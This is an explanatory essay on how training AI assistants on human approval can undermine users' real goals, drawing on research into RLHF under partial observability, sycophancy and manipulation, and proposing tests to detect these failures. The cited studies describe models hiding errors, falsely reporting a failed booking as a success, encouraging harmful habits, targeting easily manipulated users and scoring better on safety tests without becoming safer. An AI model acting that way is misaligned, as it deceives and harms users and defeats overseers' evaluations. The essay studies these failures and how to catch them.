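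The constraints partly make up for one another's weaknesses. Bob the conspiracy theorist would endorse what the AI did to him, so reflective endorsement alone would allow it, but epistemic integrity would rule it out if the theories were false. A learner whom an assistant has talked out of wanting to program may hold no false beliefs, and then only the limit on influence would help. Kanwal and Tran don't specify the size of that limit or how to measure a change in preferences, and they haven't tested the proposal, so it is more a list of things to measure than a working method.

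### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

Approval can also mislead when nobody has changed their mind. Companies train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, in which people rate or compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what happens when those people see only part of what the AI did. Such a person can only judge how good things probably are, given what they saw. If G is the true value of everything that happened, RLHF in effect maximises:

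G_obs = average of G over what the person believes may have happened

In one of their examples, an AI installs software and can hide error messages. In a version with invented numbers, the installation succeeds half the time, and success is worth 6. A failure is worth −5 if the error is visible and −6 if it is hidden, because a hidden error is harder to fix. Not trying is worth 0. If the log is blank, the user thinks there is a 10% chance that the AI hid a failure and a 90% chance that it didn't try, so they value the blank log at −0.6.

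| What the AI does | True value | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−5) = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−6) = 0 | 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 2.7 |

Training on this user's feedback would teach the AI to hide errors. Training would favor honesty only if the user were at least 83% sure that a blank log meant a hidden failure.

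Lang and colleagues use the term "deceptive inflation" for an AI getting better feedback by making people overestimate it more. The opposite failure is overjustification, where an AI gives up real value so that people don't underestimate it. They compare this to a PhD student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to plan what comes next. They prove that if what people see is fully determined by what happened, an AI that is best by people's feedback but not truly best must show at least one of these failures.

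Modelling what the person can see led to the best behaviour in three of four small experiments, while ordinary RLHF led to it in none. But some ambiguity can remain even if this modelling is perfect. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the AI would have hidden an error, so no amount of feedback would show that the user cares about the difference.

For inner-state goals, the things a person sees only partly include their own mind. An assistant trained on a learner's ratings might leave out difficulties that would have shown the learner what they had not understood, which would be deceptive inflation. It might also fill half the session with short quizzes that prove how much the learner has learned.

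### What training on approval does

The early experimental evidence came from Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to get a thumbs-up from simulated users. Within a few rounds it learned to exploit them. When a flight booking failed and the user couldn't see the error, the model said the booking had succeeded. When a user in a therapy-like chat wanted support for a harmful habit such as drug use, the model encouraged the habit.

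The model could also manipulate people selectively. When only 2% of the simulated users were easy to manipulate, it identified them from hints and behaved well with nearly everyone else. This is very hard to detect from averages. If those users' outcomes fell by 5 points on a 10-point scale, the overall average would fall by only 0.1. A random panel of 50 testers would have a 36% chance of including no one from that 2%.

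Some remedies made the problem harder to see. Adding safety examples to the training barely reduced the harm but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another AI to filter out bad conversations worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, so the experiment shows what training can do with such users but doesn't measure how common they are.

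Evidence from real people suggests that milder versions of the problem are common. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied sycophancy, AI's tendency to agree with or flatter people too much. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. In a set of disputes where an online community had judged the user to be in the wrong, the models sided with the user 51% of the time.

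In a 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues report an experiment in which 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic AI or a non-sycophantic one. Those who talked to the sycophantic AI rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the AI more and rated its answers 9% higher in quality. A person who wanted to understand their own part in a quarrel would therefore have been worse served by the AI that received the higher ratings. However, the study measured only what people intended to do, and some of them may really have been in the right.

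Companies often train a preference model to predict which answers people will like, then use its predictions as the reward. Sharma and colleagues studied Claude conversations and found high ratings where there was a risk of disempowerment. They also tested a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and it sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher.

Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, with data up to June 2026, is more reassuring. Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, had members of the public in the UK and US talk to two unnamed models and choose between them. In 49,383 votes, people rewarded substance more than flattery, and longer answers did not win more often. But if two answers were otherwise evenly matched, the one that was more sycophantic by one standard deviation still won about 53% of the time, after allowing for how good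 each model was overall. Without that correction it won 57% of the time, so a company that trained on the pooled votes would more than double the reward for flattery.

A 53% to 47% advantage is small for one answer, but training applies it millions of times in the same direction. Prolific points out that a leaderboard would not show all models becoming more sycophantic together, because it only ranks them against one another. So far, newer models in the data are no more sycophantic than older ones. AI systems scored the answers for sycophancy and substance. People voted immediately, so the study can't show which answers served them better later.

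### Tests to run

No single test covers all four ways of losing the goal, but these five have different blind spots.

| Test | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A measure never used in training | Ratings that rise without the goal | Faults that both measures share |
| Delayed endorsement | Regret, and ratings that reflect only the moment | Lasting changes to the person; false beliefs they never discover |
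| Randomised withdrawal | Dependence, and habits that people are glad to lose | Changes that persist after the assistant has gone |
| Unaided performance | A feeling of learning without the skill | Enjoyment, exhaustion, and whether the person wanted the skill |
| Gain from changing the person | Standards that have moved towards what is easy to satisfy | Whether the change was a good one |

**A measure never used in training** is most useful when the designers predict its value in advance. Suppose ratings correlated at 0.6 with scores on a separate test before training. If training raises ratings by 2.5 standard deviations, test scores should rise by about 1.5 standard deviations. If they rise by only 0.5, the ratings no longer measure what they did before training. The designers should also look at small groups of users, since an average would hide the 2% of users in Williams and colleagues'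 experiment. But if both measures reward fluent explanations, they will rise together and the designers won't notice the problem.

**Delayed endorsement** means asking people what they think of the help after its consequences have had time to appear, for instance after the exam. It would detect the regret that some people in Sharma and colleagues' study felt after sending messages that an AI had written. It would miss Bob's case, because he would still endorse his new beliefs a year later.

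**Randomised withdrawal** means taking the assistant away from a random group of willing users for a few weeks and comparing them with the rest. Kanwal and Tran cite a trial that did this with Facebook before the 2018 US election. People who lost access followed the news less and became less politically polarised. They also reported slightly greater wellbeing on average, even though they had found Facebook worth opening every day. A short trial may mostly measure the nuisance of losing a tool, and some people need the help too much to take part.

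Designers can also test for value capture by removing just one feature. If learners choose harder exercises once the streak counter is gone, the counter was steering them away from what they came to do.

**Unaided performance** is the most direct test for someone with goal L, and the earlier trials of AI assistance show how far it can differ from assisted performance. Unaided performance is the wrong test for someone with goal F. Sharma and colleagues argue that losing a skill does not always disempower a person, and give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. A low score is a problem only if the person wanted the skill or needs it to act on their own values.

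Detecting **gain from changing the person** requires a record of their standards from before they used the assistant. Suppose new learners rate a session at 3 out of 10 if it leaves them with working code they couldn't write again. Three months later, they rate the same kind of session at 8, while similar learners randomly assigned to go without the assistant move from 3 to 4. The help hasn't improved, so the 5-point rise comes entirely from a change in standards, and 4 of those points are due to the assistant. If the assistant's training rewards high ratings, changing the learners' standards has increased its reward.

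This test follows Carroll and colleagues, who define influence by comparison with how the person would have changed without the AI. A tutor who taught people to enjoy debugging would produce the same pattern, so designers can learn from the test only that there is a change to explain. They could then show learners their old answers and ask whether they stand by the new ones, though the learners will already have changed by the time they are asked.

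### Doesn't every test become a proxy?

Each of these tests is also a proxy. Once a company chooses between versions of its assistant by how well people perform unaided, it will begin to select versions that do well on that test, and the same problem returns. Laidlaw and colleagues found that even the larger model that stood in for the truth in their experiment could be hacked with enough optimisation, so they chose not to train on it.

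No measure is safe to optimise without limit, as the objection says, but the damage depends on how hard the designers select. Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem still guarantees a gain at a correlation of 0.6 if the designers use a test once, to choose between three finished versions. That guarantee does not cover training on the same test for thousands of steps. The designers should therefore keep the tests out of training, use them rarely, and replace any test they have relied on many times.

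Using several tests also makes each one harder to exploit. If four measures each correlate at 0.6 with the goal and their errors are independent, their average correlates at 0.83. Choosing the best of 100 options by that average gains 2.1 on the goal, compared with 1.5 for a single measure. This improvement depends heavily on the errors being independent. Four questionnaires about how clear an explanation felt would share most of their errors, but a rating, an unaided exercise and a trial without the assistant probably would not.

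Someone also has to be free to discard a test. Nguyen's walker stays in charge of the step counter by asking now and then whether it still helps their health, and an assistant's designers can do the same with a quiz. The learner can help, because they may know things no test was designed to measure. If a learner's scores are rising but they say they no longer enjoy programming, the designers should look into it before deciding that the assistant is working.
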